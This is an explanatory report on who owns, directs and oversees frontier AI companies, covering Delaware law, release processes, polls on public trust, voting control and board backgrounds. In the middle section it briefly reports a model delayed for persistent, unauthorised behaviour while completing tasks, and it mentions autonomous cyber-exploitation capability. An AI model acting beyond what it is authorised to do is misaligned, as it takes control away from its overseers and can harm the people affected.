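# Shareholders, technical expertise and public trust in the governance of AI companies

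## Who owns, directs and manages an AI company?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are two of the largest. Building these models is very expensive, and the money has come from founders, venture funds, cloud and chip suppliers, non-profits and, increasingly, buyers of public shares. Few of these owners could look at the results of a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, and judge whether the test was a good one. Yet the companies they own regularly decide whether to train, test, release, restrict or stop a model, and these technical safety decisions depend on technical evidence about the model's risks.

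The ownership of AI companies attracts interest because a company's wrong decision can hurt people who own no shares and have never used its product. People disagree about whether owners whose expertise is mainly financial can oversee an AI company at all, and about who makes its safety decisions in practice.

### Shareholders, directors, officers and staff

Shareholders have a claim on the company's profits and elect its board of directors. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* has the board manage the business or direct those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders have no right to manage daily operations, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts. They can sue directors, vote on some major transactions, and usually remove directors by majority vote, with or without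 giving a reason.

The board appoints and supervises the officers, above all the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Delaware law sets few requirements for directors. They must be human beings but need not own shares, and the charter or bylaws may add other qualifications. An AI company could therefore require some of its directors to understand machine learning, though the statute does not oblige it to.

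Engineers and researchers have no formal place in this scheme, but everyone above them depends on their reports. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers, employees or outside experts tell them, provided the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. This protection is sensible because no board could master everything a large company does, but it also means that directors can do their job lawfully without being able to check any of the company's safety tests.

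### The legal terms

Directors and officers owe a *fiduciary duty*, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Under the duty of loyalty, an AI company director who owns a large stake in a chip maker may not steer an order to it for her own gain. She must also learn about a model's risks before she votes on its release, as part of her duty of care. Courts generally defer to directors who have acted loyally and carefully, so a decision that turns out badly is not in itself a breach. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes this principle as the business judgment rule.

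A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is one, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Its directors may weigh that purpose against profit when deciding whether to deploy a system.

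Delaware's Court of Chancery gave its first decision on public benefit corporations in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders. The court concluded that this rule does not set the standard of conduct for directors of a public benefit corporation, who must balance shareholders' interests with other interests. The shareholders who sued lost because they had not alleged enough to overcome a statutory safe harbour for directors' balancing decisions. This legal form therefore lets directors put safety ahead of money, but it does much less to make them do so, because only shareholders, not the public, can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic pointed out when it described its own structure in 2023.

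*Multi-class shares* carry different numbers of votes depending on their class. Suppose a company's founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, and investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%. A class can also carry votes but only a very small financial claim. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design, the company's Class T shares work this way, and they let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect directors.

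The founder in that example is also a *controlling shareholder*, a person or group with enough votes to decide most shareholder matters alone. Under Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest, a shareholder can qualify by holding a majority of the votes or the right to name most of the board. A holder with as little as a third of the votes can also qualify if they have managerial authority and the combination gives them power equivalent to a majority holder's. A chief executive with 35% of the votes might well qualify, unlike a passive fund with the same share.

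### The kinds of owner

A finance-oriented owner is a shareholder whose expertise and aim are mainly financial, such as a venture fund, an asset manager or a pension fund. AI companies have several other kinds of owner, and they differ in what they want and how long they can wait for it. The table shows tendencies, and individual owners may be exceptions.

| Owner | What it mainly wants | How long it expects to hold |
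|---|---|---|
| Founders | Influence over the company's direction, reputation, wealth | Often for as long as they work there, and beyond |
| Employees | Pay in shares they can eventually sell; for many, the work itself | A few years, until they own the shares outright and can find a buyer |
| Venture funds | A large multiple of the money they put in | Commonly five to ten years, since they must return cash to their own investors |
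| Asset managers and pension funds | Returns across a portfolio of many companies | Indefinitely for index funds, months or years for active ones |
| Suppliers who also invest | Sales of chips or computing power, and access to models | As long as the commercial relationship pays |
| Parent companies | Models for their own products | Indefinitely |
| Non-profits | A stated mission, and the money to pursue it | Indefinitely |

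A six-month delay costs a venture fund near the end of its life far more than it costs an index fund. The index fund also owns shares in companies across the rest of the economy, which a serious AI accident could damage, so it has at least a theoretical reason to care about harms that a single-company investor could ignore. A chip supplier earns money from each larger training run, whether or not the model succeeds.

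Even the owners who seem least motivated by money can have a stake in the share price. A non-profit has one if its wealth is mostly shares in the AI company, and so do the employees who run the safety tests if much of their pay is in shares.

### How a model gets released

A *safety framework* is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

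The process begins with automated evaluations. Staff run them on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it, and compare the scores with levels set in advance. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and costlier evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

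OpenAI's Astra model went through this stage in public. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. After more tests, the company believed by 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Given suitable tools and access, the model could find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

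Once a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well each one works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group may then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The group lacks what is known in AI governance as *stop authority*, the power to halt a model's training, release or use rather than just advise against it.

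The last step is review by the board, whose Safety and Security Committee can demand information and, where necessary, reverse a decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had delayed model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring. The public learned of these delays from courtroom testimony, which suggests that board review is not normally very visible.

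A company can also stop a release at an earlier stage. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Under the framework, the chief executive could still make the decision or delegate it. The episode is good evidence that staff concerns can stop a launch when executives share them, but it provides little evidence of what happens when executives do not.

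The people who do this work can change faster than the rules. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written largely for regulators, still referred readers to the decision process described above. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its work monitoring catastrophic risks to other groups. It is hard to tell from outside whether that weakened the testing or only moved it.

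Anthropic's process is similar, but its board is less involved in ordinary decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are informed afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that the company's models add little to the danger already posed by other developers' models.

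Public release is also a late point to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates safeguards for research, use inside the company and use by outside customers, and a model can do damage at any of these stages. An overseer who first hears about a model when it is ready for sale has missed at least two earlier decisions, about research and internal use.

### Knowledge, incentive and power

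To judge anyone who claims to oversee such a process, it helps to ask whether they understand the evidence, have reason to act on it, and have the power to act. The same questions apply to a pension fund, a founder with a doctorate in physics, a safety researcher and an outside evaluator.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should have the relevant knowledge. Its incentives are less clear, because the leadership it advises chooses its members. It also has no power to stop anything. The chief executive has that power, but also the strongest commercial reasons not to use it. A venture fund with a board seat has a vote and a motive to protect its investment, but probably cannot tell a strong safety case from a weak one.

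Passing two of the tests is not much use if the third fails. A majority shareholder who cannot understand the evidence will tend to approve whatever management proposes, so management controls the decision in practice even though the shareholder has the legal right to make it. Overseers can draw on other people's expertise, and boards already do this. In September 2026, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, to its board's Safety and Security Committee. Directors without that background depend on the quality of the people who advise them, and management often chooses those people.

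### Does ownership matter for safety?

The case that it matters who elects the board starts with harm to outsiders. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public has no contract with it and nothing to bargain with. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the larger such spillovers are, the less the usual rules of corporate governance will serve the public, because elections, lawsuits and directors' pay in shares all push boards towards shareholders' financial interests. If AI has very large spillovers, as it could, then it matters who elects the board and what they want. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its own structure well, but its reasoning does not depend on that structure being good.

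The argument against ownership making much difference is that competition constrains AI companies whoever owns them. A company that falls behind loses customers, staff and access to capital, whether its shares are held by a non-profit or a hedge fund. Anthropic makes a version of this argument. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever others did. Its current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the ground that if careful developers pause while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Both companies decided they needed to allow for what rivals do, even though neither has an ordinary ownership structure.

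Before an AI company relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival, someone has to judge whether the rival really has dropped its own and whether matching it would add much risk. A company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to answer in its own favour. OpenAI's framework requires the company to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. It does not require a special board vote. At Anthropic, a decision to go ahead rests largely on such comparisons with rivals, and both the board and the trust must approve it. The answer therefore depends on who chose the directors and trustees and on whether they can understand the argument.

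## Does the public trust the people who own and run AI companies?

The public has no vote in AI companies, so opinion polls are one of the few ways to learn what people think of the companies' decision-makers. Americans mostly have a low opinion of them.

Low trust can limit what a company or regulator can do. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) argue in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that people may resist even technically sound oversight if they distrust the institution in charge of it. Low trust does not prove that a company makes bad decisions, however, since few respondents could judge a safety test better than a pension fund could.

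### The American surveys

Anthropic (2026), an AI company, commissioned the largest survey, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It is part of a series called the Anthropic Public Record. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covers only 1,690 adults, interviewed on 18 and 19 June, but has more detailed questions about motives and authority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, deals with the leaders of AI companies. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey on tech leaders in general. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) concerns businesses that use AI, most of which do not build it.

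| Survey | What respondents judged | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Whether they trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Whether AI companies or the government should have the final say in safety disputes | 15% for companies |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | 24% "a lot" or "some" |
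| Gallup, 2026 | Whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Ludwig, November 2026 | Whether they have confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% |

Pew's respondents had less confidence in tech leaders than in any other group Pew asked about. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

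Anthropic's result is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company. Some of its other findings favour the company's policy positions. Anthropic promotes mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and 71% of its respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. But pollsters with no stake in the industry have found similar support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

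### Why the figures differ

The two lowest figures in the table come from questions about who should decide. Someone can believe that a chief executive is honest and still not want her to decide alone whether to sell a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll from 13 November, is about the character of the heads of major AI companies rather than any particular decision. Pew's question is about whose interests leaders serve. "Tech leaders" may also bring to mind people who run phone makers, online shops and social networks.

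The answer options also affect the results. Verasight let people say they were unsure who should have the final say, and 35% did, while nearly everyone in the Quinnipiac poll gave a definite answer. Among Verasight respondents who picked a side, about 23% chose the companies, close to Quinnipiac's 24%. Anthropic kept people who skipped a question or answered "don't know" in its percentages, which lowers every figure it reports. Part of the apparent gap between these surveys may therefore come from their methods rather than from what people think of AI companies.

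Events could explain some of the rest, since Quinnipiac's poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, while Anthropic's interviews took place almost a year earlier. None of these pollsters asked the same people several versions of the question at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes. Gallup found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell slightly, from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, though it was lower still in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, it fell much further, from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026.

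### Companies, governments and experts

Most Americans do not trust other institutions with AI either. In Anthropic's survey, 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it, 20% trusted international bodies and 19% trusted state and local government. These figures were only four or five percentage points higher than the figure for AI companies. Far more people, 43%, trusted independent experts.

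People may have valued independent experts for their knowledge or for their distance from the company. The survey cannot show which, so the 43% should not be read as support for putting engineers in charge. Whether expertise gives anyone the right to decide for others is also a separate question from whether the public trusts experts.

Whether people favor companies or the government, and by how much, depends heavily on the task. Verasight's respondents preferred the government to have the final say in safety disputes by 49% to 15%. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to take the government's side, at 53% and 52%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Verasight also asked whether people trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge the safety of a new model, which the two were then publicly disputing. The government led by 30%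 to 14%, but 56% said they did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

By contrast, an earlier Pew survey found slightly less distrust of companies than of the government. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on interviews from 17 to 23 February. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, while 59% had little or no confidence that American companies could develop it responsibly.

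These results are compatible if people want the government to have the final say but doubt it will do the job well. Other polls fit that reading. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, yet few thought either main party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it. CBS News found that majorities in every age group and at every level of education doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI.

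People seem most opposed to each company setting its own rules. In another survey, Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to write rules for private AI developers, 53% wanted companies to work together on a shared set, and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own. Some people evidently wanted both government rules and shared company rules, since those two figures add up to more than 100%.

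The survey by Sargent and colleagues at the RAND Corporation also suggests a preference for shared control. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two kinds of partnership.

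Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but some people may have chosen it because they distrusted everyone on the list. The difference would matter to anyone designing an oversight body. The researchers also asked people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important it was to monitor the most capable systems. People who rated monitoring as more important were less inclined to leave it to companies. Each extra point went with about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above", and about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

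Support for outside checks is much higher than trust in any of the institutions that might carry them out. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. The survey offered no neutral answer, so these percentages probably include many people with weak views.

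### Motives and competence

People might distrust AI companies because they think the companies are selfish or do not know how to make AI safe. A selfish company needs different owners, incentives or legal duties, while an incompetent one needs better staff and advice.

Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Only 9% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to help the companies by favouring established firms and blocking competition. 15% thought both motives mattered equally, and 33% were unsure. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, and 53% of them chose self-interest, although they were also the age group most likely to have used an AI tool in the previous month.

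Public trust in the companies' competence is harder to measure separately. Verasight offered respondents the option of giving companies the final say "since they understand the technology better than regulators". The 85% who did not choose it may include many who accept that companies know more but still do not want them to decide. Pew's question about developing AI "responsibly" covers both ability and intention.

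Respondents seem to think the companies can build capable products. In Anthropic's survey, 75% rated AI as good as or better than humans at research tasks. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, respondents most often chose holding companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%). Both would change companies' incentives rather than their expertise. This evidence is only suggestive because Anthropic wrote the list of options, but together with Verasight's results, distrust of motives seems the better-supported explanation.

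Using AI may make people less distrustful of AI companies. About 6% of respondents to Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and they trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than the general public did. They were also disproportionately young, male and quick to adopt new technology, so their AI use may not explain their greater trust. They still wanted government involvement about as often as everyone else (74% against 71%).

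### Outside the United States

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison. The average was 54%, with 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

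There is less evidence about companies. The market researcher Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and 48% agreed that companies that use AI could be trusted to protect their personal data. That is much higher than the American figures on AI companies, but it doesn't show that the rest of the world trusts OpenAI or Anthropic to decide what to release. Ipsos asked about all companies that use AI, which would include a bank that uses it to answer customers' questions, and protecting data is a narrower task than judging whether a model is dangerous.

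These findings matter for American companies because they sell their models abroad. A person in Singapore may trust her country's regulator, but she has no more say than an American does over who sits on the board of a company in San Francisco.

### Shareholders and investors

None of these surveys included questions about shareholders or investors in AI companies. Pollsters asked about "AI companies", "leaders", "tech leaders" and "businesses", and left respondents to decide whom those words covered. The non-profit Just Capital has compared the views of investors and executives, but this does not measure whether the public trusts either group.

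A founder who runs a company and owns a large part of it is both a leader and a shareholder, so distrust of leaders probably extends to at least some owners. People who suspect AI companies of putting their own interests first would probably also be wary of investors whose main aim is a return on their money. It is much less clear that they would prefer the company's technical staff, because no pollster offered that choice.

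The closest comparison between finance and AI comes from a Verasight question about whether various industries do more good than harm. For banks and financial institutions, 38% answered more good and 20% more harm, compared with 27% and 37% for AI companies. Banks differ from venture funds, and an industry can do good without being fit to oversee an AI company, but the result is still a reason to doubt that the public trusts technologists more than financiers.

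### Public ownership

Pollsters have tested one proposal that would change who owns AI companies. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public 50% ownership of the country's largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on those companies' stock and put the shares into a national fund, which Sanders estimated would be worth nearly $7 trillion (Newsday, 2026). An independent seven-member commission would manage the fund and hold the voting shares, and citizens would receive annual dividends (The Online Citizen, *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms*, 2026).

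Verasight began interviewing the same day. It told respondents that the legislation would make AI companies transfer half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and asked whether they supported it. A random half of the sample (849 people) heard only that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 69% were in favour. The other 841 were told that Sanders had proposed it, and 64% were in favour. Chance alone could produce a gap of about five points in groups of this size. Republican support fell more, from 59% to 48%.

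Support for this drastic measure is considerable but probably soft. The bill was at most a day old, and respondents had no option to say they were unsure, which a third or more of them chose on Verasight's questions about motives and authority. Most supporters chose "somewhat" rather than "strongly". Respondents were also told nothing about the dividends, the commission or the cost to existing shareholders, who include people saving for retirement.

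The poll also cannot show whether supporters wanted control over AI or a share of the money. This matters for safety because annual dividends would give the public a financial reason to keep the companies growing. The commission's members would also be no better able than other shareholders to judge technical evidence, unless they were chosen for that ability.

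## Who holds the votes and board seats at the leading AI companies?

Giving the public half the shares in AI companies, as Sanders's bill proposes, would not necessarily give it half the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, own about 6% of its parent company, Alphabet, but have 53% of the votes. Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic but cannot vote on most matters.

The table compares eight leading developers in 2026. It includes SpaceX because SpaceX took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is the publicly traded Chinese developer. The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that was co-written by a bot and draws on the company's final prospectus.

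| Company | Largest economic owners | Who has voting control | Who elects the board | Who runs the AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, about 6%; BlackRock and Vanguard funds | Page and Brin together, 53% | Voting shareholders, so in practice Page and Brin | Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, under chief executive Sundar Pichai |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 13%; large fund managers | Zuckerberg, about 61% | In practice Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, chief executive |
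| Microsoft | Vanguard and BlackRock funds | Nobody | All shareholders | Satya Nadella, chief executive |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, about 48%; private investment funds | Musk, about 84% | Musk | Musk, chief executive and chief technical officer |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, SoftBank, employees | The foundation, through its power over board seats | The foundation | Sam Altman, chief executive |
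| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4%; founders and employees | The co-founders, 50.1% of the general vote | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, the general vote three | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, about 84% in 2024 | Liang | Liang | Liang, chief executive |
| Alibaba | Fund managers and other public shareholders | Nobody | Shareholders, but a partnership of managers nominates most directors | Eddie Wu, chief executive |

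Microsoft is the only one of the eight companies where finance-oriented owners could choose the whole board by themselves. Each Microsoft share has one vote, and no shareholder is close to a majority. At the other seven companies, some arrangement keeps most board seats with founders, managers or a body set up for a purpose other than profit.

Alibaba's managers pick most of the board meant to supervise them, through nomination rights rather than extra votes. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, can nominate up to a simple majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can name someone else to serve until the next annual meeting.

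Musk's control of SpaceX is the most complete among the listed American companies. Holders of its ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the board on their own, and all shareholders together elect the rest, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk has more than 90% of the Class B shares and a large majority of the combined vote, so he can fill every seat. The company's charter also lets him run competing businesses, Fortune (2026) reported.

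### How multi-class shares separate money from votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares. The Class A and B counts below are from its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends to shareholders before they vote. The Class C count is from its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report.

| Class | Shares in April 2026 | Votes per share | Total votes |
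|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,823,665,113 | 1 | 5,823,665,113 |
| B | 835,779,041 | 10 | 8,357,790,410 |
| C | about 5,456,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | about 12,115,000,000 | | 14,181,455,523 |

Page has 389,051,160 Class B shares, which give him 3,890,511,600 votes, or 27.4% of the total. Brin has 358,939,978 Class B shares and a few Class A shares, which give him 3,589,437,249 votes, or 25.3%. Together they have 52.7%, enough to win even if every other shareholder voted against them. If every Alphabet share had one vote, they would have about 6%, not counting any Class C shares they own.

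BlackRock, an asset manager, has almost exactly as many voting shares as Brin, about 357 million. Its shares are all Class A, so it has 2.5% of the votes, a tenth of what Brin has.

Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, control shareholder votes only when they agree. If they disagreed about a director, neither would have a majority, and the other shareholders would decide the result. The founders also lose voting power if they sell, because a Class B share becomes a one-vote Class A share when it is transferred. Alphabet pays its executives and outside directors partly in non-voting Class C stock, which lets it issue a great deal of equity without diluting the founders' votes.

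Meta's voting arithmetic is similar, except that one person has the majority. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, says that Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each, and holds 61% of the votes. Meta's (2026) attendance figures for its May shareholder meeting are consistent with this. The 342 million Class B shares present had about 3.42 billion of the company's roughly 5.62 billion votes.

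After SpaceX's first sale of shares to the public in June, Musk would have 84.4% of the votes, according to the company's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus. That figure includes options he could soon use and 1.3 billion restricted shares, which account for about a fifth of all votes. He can already vote the restricted shares, but he will own them outright only if certain conditions are met, some tied to performance.

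It used to be rare for technology companies to have more than one class of share when they went public. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found that 324 of the 3,365 American technology companies that went public from 1980 to 2025 did, or 9.6%. In 2004, the year Google went public, 3 of 61 did. In 2025, 15 of 31 did, or 48.4%. The proportion among other companies also rose, to 37.3% in 2025.

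Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that large investors have objected to these structures for years, but they have kept buying the shares. So far they have had little financial reason to stop. Ritter found that technology companies with multi-class shares beat similar companies by an average of 18.6 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

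This doesn't show that founder control causes better returns. Founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes, and a few very successful companies can pull up an average across 309 companies. Share prices are also a poor measure of how a company treats risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

Multi-class shares protect a founder's technical safety decisions from investors, whether the founder wants to delay a dangerous model despite impatient investors or release it despite worried ones. Financiers at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX don't have the votes to overrule technologists, so the usual fear that they will is mostly misplaced.

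### What the directors did before

Even a founder with a majority of the votes needs a board that can tell when he is wrong. The next table groups directors by main background at the three listed companies that founders control. The Alphabet biographies come from the proxy statement described above, and the Meta biographies come from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The SpaceX row relies on the prospectus and news profiles.

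Each director has one label, based on the work that takes up most of the career described in their biography. Finance includes investing, banking and running a company's accounts. People who founded or rose to lead a technology company count as engineers if they studied engineering, computing, mathematics or natural science. The label "AI research" applies only to directors who spent most of their careers on it.

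| Company | AI research | Other science or engineering | Finance | General management | Law or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (10 directors) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta (12) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| SpaceX (8) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Just over half of the 30 directors have a background in finance, and none is mainly an AI researcher. The engineering column includes Zuckerberg and three other founders on Meta's board, who have spent their careers running companies. If people who lead technology companies counted as managers instead, only two engineers or scientists would remain, both at Alphabet. They are John Hennessy, a computer scientist who chairs the board, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel Prize-winning chemical engineer whose laboratory uses AI to design enzymes.

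Of the three, SpaceX has the board most weighted toward finance. Quartz (2026) named nine directors in June. One of them, the Alphabet executive Donald Harrison, has since left (Free Press Journal, *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years*, 2026). Six of the other eight are professional investors, and the remaining two are Musk and the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell. The newest director, Roelof Botha, spent more than two decades at the venture firm Sequoia Capital and was PayPal's finance chief when Musk ran it (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO*, 2026). Luke Nosek, another investor, has some experience of overseeing an AI developer, since he sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it (Stockopedia, *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*).

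Giving each director a single label leaves out much of their background. Marty Chávez of Alphabet counts as a financier because of his years at Goldman Sachs and an asset manager, but he also has a doctorate in medical information sciences and was chief technology officer of a software company. Marc Andreessen of Meta has spent longer investing than building software, but he co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company. John Elkann, who runs an investment company and chairs two carmakers, could be classed as a manager rather than a financier. Companies also write these biographies to make their directors look qualified. Someone else applying the rule might classify three or four people differently, but would still struggle to find an AI researcher.

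Committee membership probably matters more than the overall count, because committees look at risks in detail. In October 2025 Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee, which its chair linked to the issues raised by generative AI. All three members, including Chávez, have finance backgrounds. Meta's risk and strategy committee has three investors and the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Its chair, Charles Songhurst, has invested in AI, which is different from having tested a model. Alphabet lets all directors attend committee meetings, so Hennessy or Arnold could join in. Both boards can also ask staff for help.

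Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is neither on Alphabet's board nor listed among the executive officers in its proxy statement. He perhaps understands Alphabet's models better than anyone else at the company, but he has no vote on the board, and directors learn what he thinks only if they ask him or Pichai passes it on.

Microsoft's board is similar. Nadella trained as an engineer, and most of the outside directors have been chief executives or finance chiefs of large companies. The two younger companies do have AI researchers on their boards. Amodei is a director of Anthropic, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, is a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Of the two, only Kolter is independent of management.

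### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Some of the firms that sell computing power, or compute, to frontier AI companies have also bought shares in those companies. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic. In November 2026, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its public offering. Zinner reports that five of these seven companies already sold Anthropic chips or compute, directly or through partners.

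All of the suppliers' shares in Anthropic are in a class with no vote on general matters, but the suppliers also have contracts that give them rights the shares do not.

Several of the deals tie money to the use of a supplier's products. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. It paid half in November, and further payments depend on more deliveries. Google still offers up to $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay the rent on it, and has bought about $1 billion of stock. Other terms cover what happens if Anthropic misses a payment.

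These contracts can affect safety even if Amazon and Google never threaten Anthropic or mention the payments. The company owed about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in commitments over a much longer period, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It expected to net about $117 billion from its share sales. If it held back a model for six months because of a worrying test result, it would lose the revenue and still owe its suppliers, which would put pressure on the chief executive.

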